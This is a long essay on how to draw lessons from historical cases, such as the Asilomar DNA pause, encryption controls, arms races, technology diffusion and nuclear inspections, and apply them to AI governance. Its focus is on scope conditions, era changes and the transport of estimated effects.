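A scope can be too narrow or too wide. As a hypothetical example of one that is too wide, suppose researchers have called for 20 voluntary pauses, 10 in small fields with public funding and 10 in large commercial fields. In the small fields 8 pauses held, and in the large fields only 1 did. A scope that covers all 20 gives a success rate of 45%, but the rate is 80% in small fields and 10% in large ones, so the average describes neither. The scope is too wide because it includes cases where the cause works differently, and someone who used the average to advise a large commercial field would overestimate the chance of success more than fourfold.

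Someone else might limit the claim to biologists who paused their work in 1974, where the record is 1 of 1. No later event could contradict that claim, but it only describes the original case. It also leaves out the other nine small fields, which would have been useful to anyone advising another.

With 20 cases, a researcher could keep the wide scope and add the type of field to the explanation. Goertz and Mahoney find that this option attracts quantitative researchers more than qualitative researchers. They describe the choice as a trade-off, since a more general claim either becomes more complicated or fits the individual cases less well. With one or two cases, there is too little evidence to estimate the added factor's effect, so restricting the scope is usually the only honest choice.

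### Conditions added after a failure

When a lesson fails in a new case, its defenders can restrict its scope after the fact by finding a difference between the new case and the old one and declaring that difference a condition. They will nearly always find one. Suppose we describe technologies by six yes-or-no features, and two unrelated technologies have an independent 50% chance of matching on each. They will match on all six only 1 time in 64, so in more than 98% of failures the defenders will have at least one difference to blame, whether or not it had anything to do with the failure. If they restrict the scope every time, no evidence can count against the lesson.

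Greenwald, Leippe and colleagues (1986), in *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?*, describe a less visible version of the problem in psychology. Researchers who expect a certain result keep revising their procedures until they get it, then publish findings that are too general, because the result may depend on details of the final procedure that nobody has listed as conditions. Their example is the forty-year history of the sleeper effect, the idea that a message people at first discount becomes more persuasive over time. A policy analyst does something similar by searching past technologies until one supports the recommendation, then leaving out the others.

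Analysts should write down the scope conditions before examining the case they want to apply the lesson to, and use the causal mechanism to explain why each one matters. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide for people who run field experiments, likewise advises that extrapolation isn't mechanical and that theory should guide it. Analysts should also predict what happens where a condition is absent. For example, someone who says that a pause failed because the field was commercial must expect pauses to usually fail in other commercial fields, and should drop the condition if they usually succeed.

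We also need evidence, independent of the outcome, that the condition was present. Experimenters can build conditions into a study, and *On Scope Conditions* (Foschi, 1997) covers how to do this and how to check that it worked. Historians can only check whether the conditions were present. If a lesson applies only when scientists agree about a danger, letters and minutes from before the outcome are better evidence of agreement than memoirs, because people tend to remember more agreement once something has succeeded.

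### The Asilomar conference

The 1975 conference on recombinant DNA is a good case to try this on, because people often cite it as a model for AI. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg of Stanford University and some colleagues worried that the new technique might put cancer genes into harmless bacteria or make disease-causing bacteria resistant to antibiotics, and that these bacteria might escape from an ordinary city laboratory. In 1974 they published a letter in three leading journals asking scientists to stop certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks.

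In a 2008 essay quoted by Vermeer, Berg recalled that academic and industrial laboratories "universally observed" the moratorium. The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, claim only considerable buy-in. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on a framework that included special containment for risky experiments. Vermeer says they decided to resume research under restrictions, while Aidinoff and Kaiser say they recommended extending the pause. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American biomedical research, based its official guidelines for the scientists it funded on the Asilomar recommendations.

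Aidinoff and Kaiser dispute the usual lesson of Asilomar, that scientists who foresee a danger can govern themselves, because they think scientists played only a small part. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held a hearing on the research. A local review board then met in public twice a week through the autumn, and the city would have banned the experiments if the board had failed to agree on rules. The ordinance of February 1977 went beyond the federal rules by requiring a biohazards committee and regular inspections. Citizens in six other places, including Ann Arbor and Berkeley, also debated the Asilomar rules and chose not to adopt them unchanged. Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry, so strict rules at least didn't drive the industry away.

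This history supports a narrower claim than the usual one. The scientists requested a temporary pause (X), and their field observed it until public bodies had rules to put in its place (Y), because the request appealed to norms that the researchers already shared (M). The accounts of participants and historians suggest seven conditions, which we can compare with AI in late 2026:

- Insiders raised the alarm. This is present for AI. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued for a slower industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026).
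- The researchers agreed that the danger was real. Vermeer thinks that this agreement, in a fairly small community, made the pause succeed, and in 2024 he saw nothing like it in AI. Developers have moved closer since, but agreement on a slowdown is still absent. The news agency ANI (September 2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, reported that the head of OpenAI supported Amodei. ETV Bharat (September 2026), in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.
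- The question was narrow and technical. This is absent for AI as a whole. Vermeer's list of concerns runs from lost jobs and biased decisions to human extinction.
- Few of the researchers had a commercial reason to continue. This is absent, since private companies lead AI development, as Vermeer notes. Berg's own later view points the same way. In the 2008 essay he thought such a meeting would be much harder to organize than in the 1970s, when most of the researchers worked at public institutions and could speak without worrying about a company's interests.
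- The work involved physical material that regulators could inspect. Whether this holds for AI is unknown. Vermeer says that it depends on whether dangerous models will go on needing specialized hardware.
- Public bodies could make the rules binding. This is absent at the federal level in the United States. The accord on advanced AI that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, according to the Associated Press (September 2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.
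- Rivals took part. Five Soviet scientists came to Asilomar and joined the consensus. For AI this is unknown. Axios (September 2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported an agreement to talk, which is a long way from a joint pause.

Aidinoff and Kaiser's account of nuclear physics shows why the last condition might matter. When some journals began holding back papers on nuclear fission, Soviet physicists noticed the gap. They took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible and pressed their government harder to take the possibility seriously.

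Seven conditions are too many to draw from one success. Some are probably accidents of the 1970s, and together they come close to describing only the original case. A later episode in the same science helps narrow them down. By 2015 a new tool, CRISPR-Cas9, had made it possible to edit human embryos in ways that later generations would inherit, and scientists quickly called for a moratorium. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos. Some other researchers had known and had not stopped him. He had broken the rules of China's health and science ministries and went to prison for three years. When scientists called for a global moratorium again in 2019, many leading colleagues said it was unnecessary and unhelpful.

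In this case insiders had raised the alarm, the work took place in laboratories and clinics, and governments had rules, so these conditions weren't enough to make a pause hold. According to Vermeer, the debate had come to include difficult ethical questions, more groups had a stake in it, and more money was involved. Since all of this changed together, the comparison can't show which change mattered most. The two pauses also can't be judged by the same standard, because edited children are hard to hide, whereas a forbidden experiment with bacteria in 1974 could have gone unnoticed. The claim that everyone complied with the 1974 pause comes from one of its organizers.

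### Vermeer's four technologies

Vermeer compares the characteristics of four technologies that people already propose as models for AI governance. The first four columns below give his ratings. The last column applies the same characteristics to his scenario in which AI is dangerous but easy to develop, assuming that general-purpose computers are enough to build it.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | AI that is dangerous and easy to build |
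|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Decreasing | No | No | No |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Perhaps not |

Vermeer's "No" for dual use under genetic engineering depends partly on how the case is defined. Vermeer treats biological weapons as a separate subject and rates biotechnology as it was at the time of Asilomar.

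He makes three conditional recommendations. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor, elements of nuclear governance may help, including something like the IAEA, provided all parties agree on the risks. If AI poses little risk, governments could leave standards to private bodies, as they did with the Internet. If AI is dangerous but easy to develop, he thinks the approach taken to genetic engineering may be more useful than aggressive controls.

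That last recommendation fits the table badly, because AI of that kind matches encryption in every row and genetic engineering in only two. Vermeer bases it on what happened when the US government tried to restrict encryption. Determined users got it anyway, American software companies probably lost sales abroad, and the weak versions that companies built for export left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. This is a good argument against copying the encryption controls, but it isn't evidence that the biologists' approach would work for software. Vermeer says that strict laws on cell cultures and human subjects provide much of the control over genetic engineering.

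Vermeer's comparison also can't show which characteristic matters. Four yes-or-no characteristics allow 16 combinations, and his cases cover only four. Every pair of cases differs on at least two characteristics. He chose the technologies partly because they were so different, which gives him a wide range of lessons but makes it hard to isolate a cause.

A comparison within the history of encryption is more informative. In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop public funding of cryptography research and warned that a scientific meeting would break arms export rules. After a public outcry, it held talks with academics in 1979, and they agreed on a limited review of research for security risks. Over the next two decades, banks, online shops and hospitals came to need strong encryption, the agreement dissolved, and the government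 dismantled most of the export controls soon after a National Academies report criticized them in 1996. The product was intangible throughout, so intangibility alone can't explain why controls worked better at first. Either the loss of agreement or the growth of commercial interest can explain it, but the two happened together, as they did with embryo editing.

### Wording a lesson with its scope

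Agreement about the danger, a narrow technical question and little money at stake are the conditions with the best support. Each has a reason in the mechanism, since an appeal to shared norms is weaker when researchers disagree about what is at risk or would lose a lot by complying, and the embryo case provides a failure where all three were weaker. A careful study would keep these and say that the evidence can't separate them. It would exclude military races, because the fission episode suggests that silence can alarm a rival. It would also put "temporary" into the description of the cause, because people who expect to resume their work are agreeing to something different from a ban. Such a study could word the lesson like this:

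Researchers who request a temporary pause in their own field can make it hold until public bodies write binding rules, provided that the field's members agree the danger is real, can treat it as a question of laboratory safety, and have little money at stake. The pause can hold because the request appeals to norms they already share. This claim rests on one success, recombinant DNA from 1974 to 1976, and does not cover military races. It leads us to expect that such requests will usually fail where these conditions are missing, as they are for AI in October 2026.

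## Do causes work the same way in different eras?

A historical lesson often depends on features of its period, such as who paid for research or which states were strongest. Historians can easily overlook conditions that stayed constant throughout the period, because the records contain no example of what happens without them. A lesson from the 1940s may therefore fail in the 2020s because it depended on a condition that has since changed and that historians of the 1940s had no reason to mention.

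Falleti and Lynch (2009), in *Context and Causal Mechanisms in Political Analysis*, explain how the same mechanism can produce different results. In one of their examples, people take the number of others doing something as a sign that it is worth doing. This happens when depositors rush to withdraw money from a bank, when doctors prescribe a new drug because their colleagues do, and when bystanders join a protest. Someone who knew only the mechanism couldn't predict which of these outcomes would follow.

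They borrow an example from the sociologist Ray Pawson. Gunpowder's chemistry lets a spark set it off, but only if there is enough powder and the air isn't too damp. Someone who had studied gunpowder only in a desert would conclude that sparks cause explosions, and would be right about every case they had seen. They would have no reason to list dry air as a scope condition until they tried it in the rain.

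### Why one date seldom separates two eras

Falleti and Lynch describe a context as having layers that change at different speeds. Lynch studied why some welfare states spend far more on the elderly than on children and working-age adults. Part of her answer is that governments left old programs in place while the population aged and labor markets closed to younger job seekers, which changed the programs' effects. A historian who started a new period only when a government passed a major law would miss this change.

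Conditions in nuclear history also changed at different times. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly in 1949, owning the world's uranium ore was no longer practical by the 1950s, and the superpowers became vulnerable to each other in the years that followed. Lessons about owning mines and lessons about bargaining under a nuclear monopoly therefore stopped applying at different times, though both come from "the early nuclear age".

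Falleti and Lynch advise researchers to use theory to decide which layers of context matter most for the outcome, and to divide time where those layers change. A slow background shift may mark a new period as well as a war does. Comparable periods can also begin differently in different places. A study of how countries became democracies might start with a lost war in one country and economic growth in another.

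Falleti and Lynch also suggest starting from the definition of the thing under study. Falleti defines decentralization, the transfer of power to local governments, as a reform of the state, so a new type of state is a new context. Oligarchic states decentralized to balance national and regional elites, developmentalist states to help regional economies grow, and neoliberal states to shrink the national bureaucracy. Falleti and Lynch treat these as three different processes that share a name. "Government control of a technology" may be similar. In 1946 it meant that the US government would decide what to do with laboratories and atomic bombs it owned. For AI it mostly means regulating private companies, so a lesson about controlling government-owned technology might not apply to privately owned technology, whatever the date.

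Almost any change can be treated as a boundary between contexts once the outcome is known, so Falleti and Lynch also want theory to identify the relevant context in advance. The studies of arms races show how much conclusions depend on the choice of boundary.

### Military build-ups before and after 1945

People who worry about an AI race between the United States and China often assume that arms races lead to war. Political scientists have tested this since the 1970s. They usually collect militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, and compare those that followed a build-up on both sides with those that didn't.

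Michael Wallace's 1979 study found that disputes between states in an arms race escalated to war far more often than other disputes. Critics replied that his index could count a build-up by one side as a race, and that he had split the world wars into many pairs of enemies and counted each pair as separate confirmation. When Paul Diehl recounted in 1983, most of the difference disappeared. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, combined the critics' measures with different sets of disputes and found a significant link in every combination. The row for Sample below covers disputes involving major states and uses Diehl's measure.

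| Study | Became wars after a mutual build-up | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample (1997) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Sample's rates differ greatly from Wallace's, but a build-up was still associated with roughly triple the risk of war. She also found that many of the disputes Wallace and Diehl had counted as arms races without war were followed by war between the same countries within five years. *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik* (Sample, 1998) found that the link remained after controlling for the issue in dispute, earlier disputes, the burden of defense spending and the balance of power.

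*The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) compares disputes before and after the Second World War, separating those between major states, those between minor states, and mixed disputes between a major and a minor state. Overall, mutual build-ups raised the chance of war in the first two groups but not in mixed disputes. After 1945, though, Sample found no pattern of escalation among major states, and the patterns in the other two groups changed substantially. Territorial disputes were much more likely to escalate than other disputes under virtually all circumstances. The link between territorial disputes and escalation therefore seems to hold across eras much better than the link between arms races and escalation.

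A split at 1945 can't isolate the effect of nuclear weapons, the obvious explanation, because the same few years brought the United Nations and a contest between two superpowers, and only one state had the bomb until 1949. Other causes may also be involved, since the change also occurred among minor states, most of which had no nuclear weapons, though some had allies that did. Sample argues for an explanation that combines real threats, the psychology of leaders and shared ideas about how states behave.

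The strength of a "no pattern" finding also depends on the number of disputes it covers. If disputes after a build-up still became wars 26% of the time, five in a row would stay peaceful 22% of the time by chance, and ten in a row about 5% of the time. Those figures assume that the disputes are independent, but a series of Cold War crises between the same two governments is closer to one long case. The evidence of a change is therefore weaker than a count of disputes suggests.

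A third period helps separate the effect of nuclear weapons from that of the superpower contest. In *The Steps to War*, Senese and Vasquez divide the disputes from 1816 to 2001 into those up to 1945, those during the Cold War and those after it. Nuclear weapons remained after the Cold War, but the superpower contest ended. The change should therefore have continued into the 1990s if the weapons explain it, while the older pattern could have returned if the contest does. However, the post-Cold War period they studied lasted only about a decade, which leaves little time to observe wars between major states.

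Studies that start from disputes leave out arms races that prevented a dispute from arising, which are the cases a believer in deterrence would want to count. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious, in which case some third factor might produce both. Douglas Gibler and colleagues (2005) included the missing races by identifying arms races among rival states whether or not a dispute followed. Between 1816 and 1993, races were associated with more disputes and more wars. Yet only 13 of 79 wars from 1816 to 1992 came after an arms race, so arms races can't explain most wars.

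*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) reaches a more reassuring result from 75 years of data on defense spending and armed conflict. Higher spending had no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run and led to a small but lasting decline in conflict over the long run. This doesn't refute Sample, because the paper measures national spending instead of mutual build-ups before a dispute, and 75 years is too short to cover both of her eras fully. The result is at least consistent with her finding that arming had different consequences after 1945.

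For the United States and China, the record since 1945 is the better starting point because both have nuclear weapons. It would no longer be if AI let one side destroy the other's nuclear weapons before they could be used. None of these studies measures a race between companies to build better models, so applying even a firm finding about armies and navies to that race would require an argument that it alarms governments as a military buildup does.

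### How the spread of technology sped up

The time a new technology takes to reach a country has fallen more gradually. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, followed 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies arrived faster. An earlier draft (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated 47 years.

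Nobody recorded the arrival of each technology in each country, so these lags come from a model. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, explain the method. In a simplified form, the (logarithmic) use of a technology in year t follows this curve:

use = a + b·t + c·ln(t − v − D)

Here v is the year of invention and D is the country's adoption lag. Ten years after the technology arrives, the logarithm rises by about 0.10 a year, but after fifty years it rises by only 0.02 a year. If use is growing fast but that growth is slowing sharply, the country probably adopted the technology recently. Economists can estimate D from this bend in the curve even if the records begin long after the technology arrived. The constant a moves the whole curve up or down and captures how intensively the country uses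 the technology. Comin and Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), extended the earlier model to separate this intensity from the lag, using data on 25 technologies and 139 countries.

Fink and colleagues added recent digital and renewable energy technologies, for a total of 31. The average lag is 41 years, but it fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. Someone who applied the average to a new technology could overestimate its lag by 26 years, and by more for AI if it spreads faster still. Intensity of use followed a different pattern. Developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones, and for older technologies this gap widened over time even as arrival sped up. Fink and colleagues see signs that the gap is closing only for technologies from after 2000.

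The 15-year figure may be somewhat too low. Suppose ten countries adopt a technology invented in 2000 after 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 years. Their true average lag is 27.5 years, but by 2025 a researcher can observe only the first five adoptions, whose average lag is 15 years. This bias always makes adoption in the newest era look faster than it is. It is small if nearly every country has already adopted the recent technologies in the sample, as may be true of some digital ones.

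The choice of dates matters less here than it did for arms races. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) splits its technologies at 1925 and finds that countries caught up with one another three times faster on the later ones. A steady trend would produce a similar difference at almost any dividing line, so the result does not show that 1925 was a turning point. The paper also finds that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next. Someone planning for AI might therefore have better evidence about which countries will use it most than about how soon they will use it.

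### One accelerating economy or several eras?

A dispute over economic growth raises the same problem on a scale of millennia and affects forecasts of AI's consequences. Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that the world economy's growth rate had risen in proportion to its size since the beginning of farming. If so, the same process has operated in every period. More people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and output supports more people. AI that could do research would supply ideas without extra people, so those who accept this account have a reason to expect growth to accelerate again.

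Suppose the growth rate is s × Y^B, where Y is the size of the economy and s is a constant. With B = 0, growth is exponential, so an economy that doubles in 1,000 years goes on doubling every 1,000 years. With B = 1, as in Kremer's version, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next take 500, 250 and so on, and after 2,000 years in total the formula gives an infinite economy. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), a popular account of this pattern, says that an economist in ancient Egypt or Rome with modern methods could have predicted infinite growth around the early twenty-first century.

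Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little support for the idea that growth has followed a single trend. Growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off transition explains the evidence at least as well as a single trend does. Most figures for earlier periods are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also thinks Kremer's model exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before modern times.

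An error in a single population estimate can remove the apparent acceleration. With illustrative populations of 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years afterwards. If the AD 1 figure should have been 1.5 times as high, the doubling times would be about 1,670 and 2,040 years, which means growth slowed. One commenter who defended continuous acceleration against Garfinkel accepted that errors of this size were likely.

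That commenter still thought acceleration was the better explanation. The rival account has separate growth rates for foraging, farming and industry, plus dates for the changes between them, so it should fit any data more easily because it has more numbers to adjust. It also fits badly after 1500, where the data are best, because growth kept accelerating instead of jumping once. Scholars who distrust ancient population figures as guesswork should also distrust the traditional picture of sudden revolutions. Another commenter preferred distinct jumps because it was easier to describe specific causes for them than a mechanism for smooth acceleration.

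David Roodman's model, published by the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, also treats history as one process in which a larger economy has more capacity to innovate. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B equals 1, when the important question was whether B is above zero. He estimates that B has been about 0.55 since 10,000 BC. At that value, each doubling in the example above would take about 68% as long as the one before, and the economy would still become infinite after about 3,150 years. Rejecting Kremer's exact formula therefore doesn't settle whether B is above zero.

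Recent growth also fits this account poorly. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth over the last half-century has fallen very far behind the long-run trend. One link in Kremer's loop has weakened, since richer people in most of the world now have fewer children. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected the world's population, tongue in cheek, and reached infinity in 2026. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* contains a defense of the single process, according to which the past data are a reasonable though ambiguous fit.

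Garfinkel argues persuasively that ancient data can't distinguish the two accounts. His critics argue, also persuasively, that the modern acceleration remains without those data and needs an explanation either way. Anyone forecasting explosive growth from AI should therefore argue directly that AI can replace the missing step in the feedback loop, because extrapolating from ten thousand years of growth adds little. Those who see separate eras can't rule out another jump, since on their account growth has jumped before.

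### When people have studied the earlier case

An era can differ from an earlier one even if no technology or institution has changed, because people know what happened before. Falleti and Lynch include learning among their mechanisms, since political actors draw lessons from experience and act on them. When the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, officials had no earlier failure of such a plan to learn from. American and Chinese officials discussing joint control of AI would know that the Baruch Plan failed, and the Chinese side may search an American proposal for similar terms. The history might help them avoid Baruch's mistakes, or it might make even fair terms look suspicious.

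A lesson from history can stop being true if enough people believe it and act differently as a result. Lawsuits exposed what tobacco companies had known about the hazards of smoking, and a company that knows this history could disclose hazards earlier or avoid writing them down. We can't tell from the tobacco case which to expect.

The broader question is whether a finding from one time will hold at a later one, which the political scientist Kevin Munger calls *temporal validity*. He treats it as a form of external validity in which the target lies in the future. Findings go out of date faster when their subject changes faster. A study of how people used chatbots in 2023 may already be out of date, while a study of how legislatures ratified treaties in the 1970s may still be useful.

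### Testing for a change of era

A researcher can test whether an effect has changed by choosing a date in advance and comparing the cases before and after it. The choice of date should be based on the mechanism. Nioutsikos, who studied Greece and Turkey, first used their rivalry to divide the history into periods with different normal levels of military spending, then looked for mutual build-ups within each period. With a single threshold for the whole history, a researcher could mistake ordinary spending in a tense decade for an arms race.

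Suppose a technology was the subject of ten past attempts at control, five before the chosen date and five after, and that 4 of the first 5 succeeded but only 1 of the last 5. The success rate fell from 80% to 20%, but if the same ten outcomes had come in random order, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear 21% of the time. Only a complete reversal, from 5 of 5 to 0 of 5 or the other way round, would be unlikely to occur by chance, with a probability under 1%.

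Researchers who have no date in mind can search the record for a break, but then they need stronger evidence. If they try every date in the same example that leaves at least three cases on each side, the chance of finding a gap of 60 points or more in a random order rises from 21% to 36%. An analyst who searches the history of arms control for a turning point will therefore often find one that means nothing, and there will nearly always be a plausible event close enough in time to seem to explain it.

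A third option is to keep the older cases but count them less. Larry Bartels, another political scientist, proposed in 1996 that researchers give older cases a weight between 0, which ignores them, and 1, which treats them like recent ones. The data can't fully determine the weight, so researchers should show how the answer changes as the weight does. If a recommendation holds whether nuclear cases from the 1940s count fully or hardly at all, researchers don't need to settle whether causes worked the same way then.

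### What five or ten cases can reveal

The same cause can have different effects from case to case, even within one era. Hertog (2021), in *Taking Causal Heterogeneity Seriously*, gives the example of schooling and economic growth. More schooling may raise growth on average, yet do little in a country whose labor market can't absorb educated workers. A researcher who studied that country could wrongly conclude that schooling doesn't matter, and one who found a real effect in an unusual country could wrongly assume it exists everywhere.

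Suppose researchers find the same mechanism in all five cases they study. If it worked in only 55% of cases in the population, five random cases would all show it about 5% of the time. Finding it in all five is therefore good reason to think it works in more than about half the population, and finding it in ten out of ten raises that to about three-quarters. But famous historical cases are not a random sample, and cases from another era may not belong to the population at all, so the support is weaker.

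Small numbers of cases are better at showing how something happened, since even one well-documented case can reveal the steps by which a mechanism worked. Two contrasting cases can reveal more, and Hertog argues that paired comparisons greatly strengthen this kind of research. The earlier and later American controls on encryption are one such pair, but agreement broke down just as commercial demand grew, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A researcher who suspects that commercial demand weakens controls would learn more from another technology where demand grew but agreement held than from five more episodes in which both changed together.

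## How can one measure how far AI lies from the past cases?

People who reject a comparison between AI and an earlier technology usually say the two are too different. This objection is hard to judge until someone specifies what differs and by how much.

A past case can differ from AI in four ways. The cause may act on different *units* (some authors say populations), meaning the states, companies or people it affects. The cause itself, called the *treatment*, may take a different form. The *outcome* that people care about may differ, and so may the *context*, meaning the surrounding time, place and institutions. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, credit Cronbach and Shapiro with a 1982 version of this list and add time and the mechanism as separate items.

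### A nuclear lesson on the four dimensions

One historical lesson is that inspections help keep states from secretly turning peaceful nuclear material into weapons. The last column of the table describes hypothetical inspections for an agreement that limits the size of AI training runs.

| Dimension | Nuclear inspections | A possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Units | States without nuclear weapons that joined the NPT | A few companies and the governments that could compel them |
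| Treatment | IAEA inspectors visit declared sites and check the uranium and plutonium against records | Inspectors visit data centers, count chips and check what the chips are running |
| Outcome | No material goes missing | Nobody trains a model above the agreed size |
| Context | Superpowers that both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb | The United States and China competing for the lead |

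A state can't build a nuclear bomb without a certain amount of nuclear material, so missing material is a good sign of danger. The size of an AI training run is a good sign only as long as larger runs produce more dangerous models. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, inspectors could find full compliance while the danger grew.

Differences between units and differences in context call for different evidence. Private ownership varied among the past cases, since the IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear plants, for example in Japan, so researchers can check whether it mattered. But the NPT obliges only states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons to accept inspections, not the five nuclear powers it recognizes. An AI treaty between the United States and China would put inspectors inside the two leading countries' own programs.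 Because that condition never varied among the states obliged to accept NPT inspections, evidence of its effect would have to come from elsewhere, such as the on-site inspections that Washington and Moscow accepted under START I.

Findley and colleagues warn that differences can also interact. The result of a survey experiment from 2000 might hold in 2020, and it might hold for another measure of the outcome, but it might still fail if both changed together. AI differs from nuclear inspections in every row of the table, so the lesson from inspections might not carry over to AI even if it would survive each difference alone.

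### Does the size of the effect carry over, or only its direction?

In *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation*, Slough and Tyson distinguish two standards. A mechanism has *exact* external validity between two settings if it produces the same effect in both when researchers measure it the same way. It has *sign-congruent* external validity if the effects have the same direction, even if their sizes differ.

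Suppose researchers have studied inspections in ten past agreements (the numbers are invented). Six of the agreements limited items that were easy to count, like missiles in silos, and inspections raised compliance by 50 percentage points. The other four limited items that were hard to count, like cultures of bacteria, and inspections raised compliance by 10 points. Inspections helped in both groups, but the effect was five times as large in the first.

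Knowing only whether inspections help or hurt settles few real disputes about inspecting AI, because inspections expose military and commercial secrets. A government might accept that exposure for a gain of 50 points and refuse it for a gain of 10. The direction of the effect would be enough for an official who could add inspections with almost no downside.

Generalizing the direction of an effect requires less than generalizing its size. If inspections helped in all ten past agreements, and their effect in AI lies between the smallest and largest past effects, they will help in AI too. Researchers can make the second condition more plausible by including the hardest cases they can find. The argument fails if AI is harder to inspect than any of those cases, because the effect could then fall below the smallest past effect, 10 points. It could even be negative if governments left the agreement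 to protect their secrets.

### Reweighting past effects

If the size matters, the simplest estimate for AI is the average of the ten past agreements, which is (6 × 50 + 4 × 10) / 10 = 34 points. This is a poor estimate if AI contains a different mix of countable and uncountable items. The remedy is to keep the effect for each type of item and replace the old mix with the new one:

expected effect in AI = sum over types of (past effect for that type × that type's share in AI)

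If 30% of what inspectors must check in AI is countable, such as chips, and 70% is not, such as software, the expected gain is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = 22 points. The unadjusted average would overstate the benefit by more than half. This calculation is a simple version of the *transport formula* of the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim.

The answer is right only if inspections affect countable items in AI as they did in the past, and if no other difference between AI and the past cases changes the effect. One difference that could matter is the starting level. Slough and Tyson show that it can change the size of an effect even when the mechanism is the same. In their example, the effect of a campaign that informs voters about a politician depends on how many voters already had the information. Similarly, if 70% of AI companies complied without inspections, inspections couldn't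 raise compliance by 50 points.

Reweighting on the wrong feature can make an estimate worse. In another of Slough and Tyson's examples, a program has an effect of 1 on people with a certain trait and 0.2 on everyone else. Half the people in the study have the trait, so the average effect there is 0.6. In the wider population 60% have it, so the true average is 0.68. The researchers don't know about this trait and adjust for a different, visible one, which half of the participants have but only 35% of the population. If the two traits have a correlation of 0.5 in the study, giving less weight to people with the visible trait also gives less weight to people with the hidden one. The adjusted estimate is then 0.54, farther from the truth than the original 0.6.

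The inspection example could contain the same error. Perhaps states complied because they wanted the agreements anyway, and those agreements happened to limit countable weapons. An analyst who adjusted for countability would then lower the AI estimate for the wrong reason and overlook whether governments want an AI agreement.

### When a term is missing

Suppose instead that 30% of the items in AI are countable, 50% are uncountable but of a familiar kind, and 20% belong to a category that no past agreement covered. Copies of a trained model that can run on computers anywhere might be such a category. The formula becomes

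0.3 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × ? = 20 + 0.2 × ?

and no past case can fill in the question mark. Statisticians call this a failure of *overlap*, or of common support, because overlap requires the past cases to include some that resemble the target on the features that matter. A larger sample of the same kinds of agreement wouldn't help.

How much this matters depends on the new category's share of the items. If the missing effect is between 0 and 50 points, the total lies between 20 and 30, which may be precise enough for a decision. If the new category made up 60% of the items and familiar uncountable ones only 10%, the same limits would put the total anywhere from 16 to 46. The limits of 0 and 50 are a judgment, since history provides no evidence about the new category.

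### What reweighting cannot test

Slough and Tyson argue that reweighting can't show whether a mechanism works in a new setting, because researchers who reweight have already assumed that it does. In their example, a trial of an advising program with 300 randomly chosen undergraduates at New York University gives information about that university's students. If a trial at the University of Rochester finds a similar effect, the mechanism may be at work in both places, but neither trial gives empirical information about students at Columbia. Anyone who expects the program to work there is relying on a theory of why advising helps.

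Slough and Tyson treat external validity as a property of a mechanism, and call it a "category error" to ask whether a study has it on the basis of that study alone. So more research on the Baruch Plan cannot show that the same mechanism operates in AI. A trial could, for example by letting inspectors into a few data centers whose owners had volunteered, though those owners would probably be more willing to comply than others.

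Findley and colleagues treat the gap between a study and its target as a source of error in the study's estimate. In their equation, the observed effect equals the true effect in the target plus four errors. Two arise inside the study, because the units that received the treatment differed from the others at the outset or responded to it differently. The other two arise when someone applies the result elsewhere, because the studied units don't represent the target or because the study measured a somewhat different cause or outcome from the one that matters. Findley and colleagues argue that because these errors add up, an unrepresentative sample can mislead people as badly as mistaking correlation for causation.

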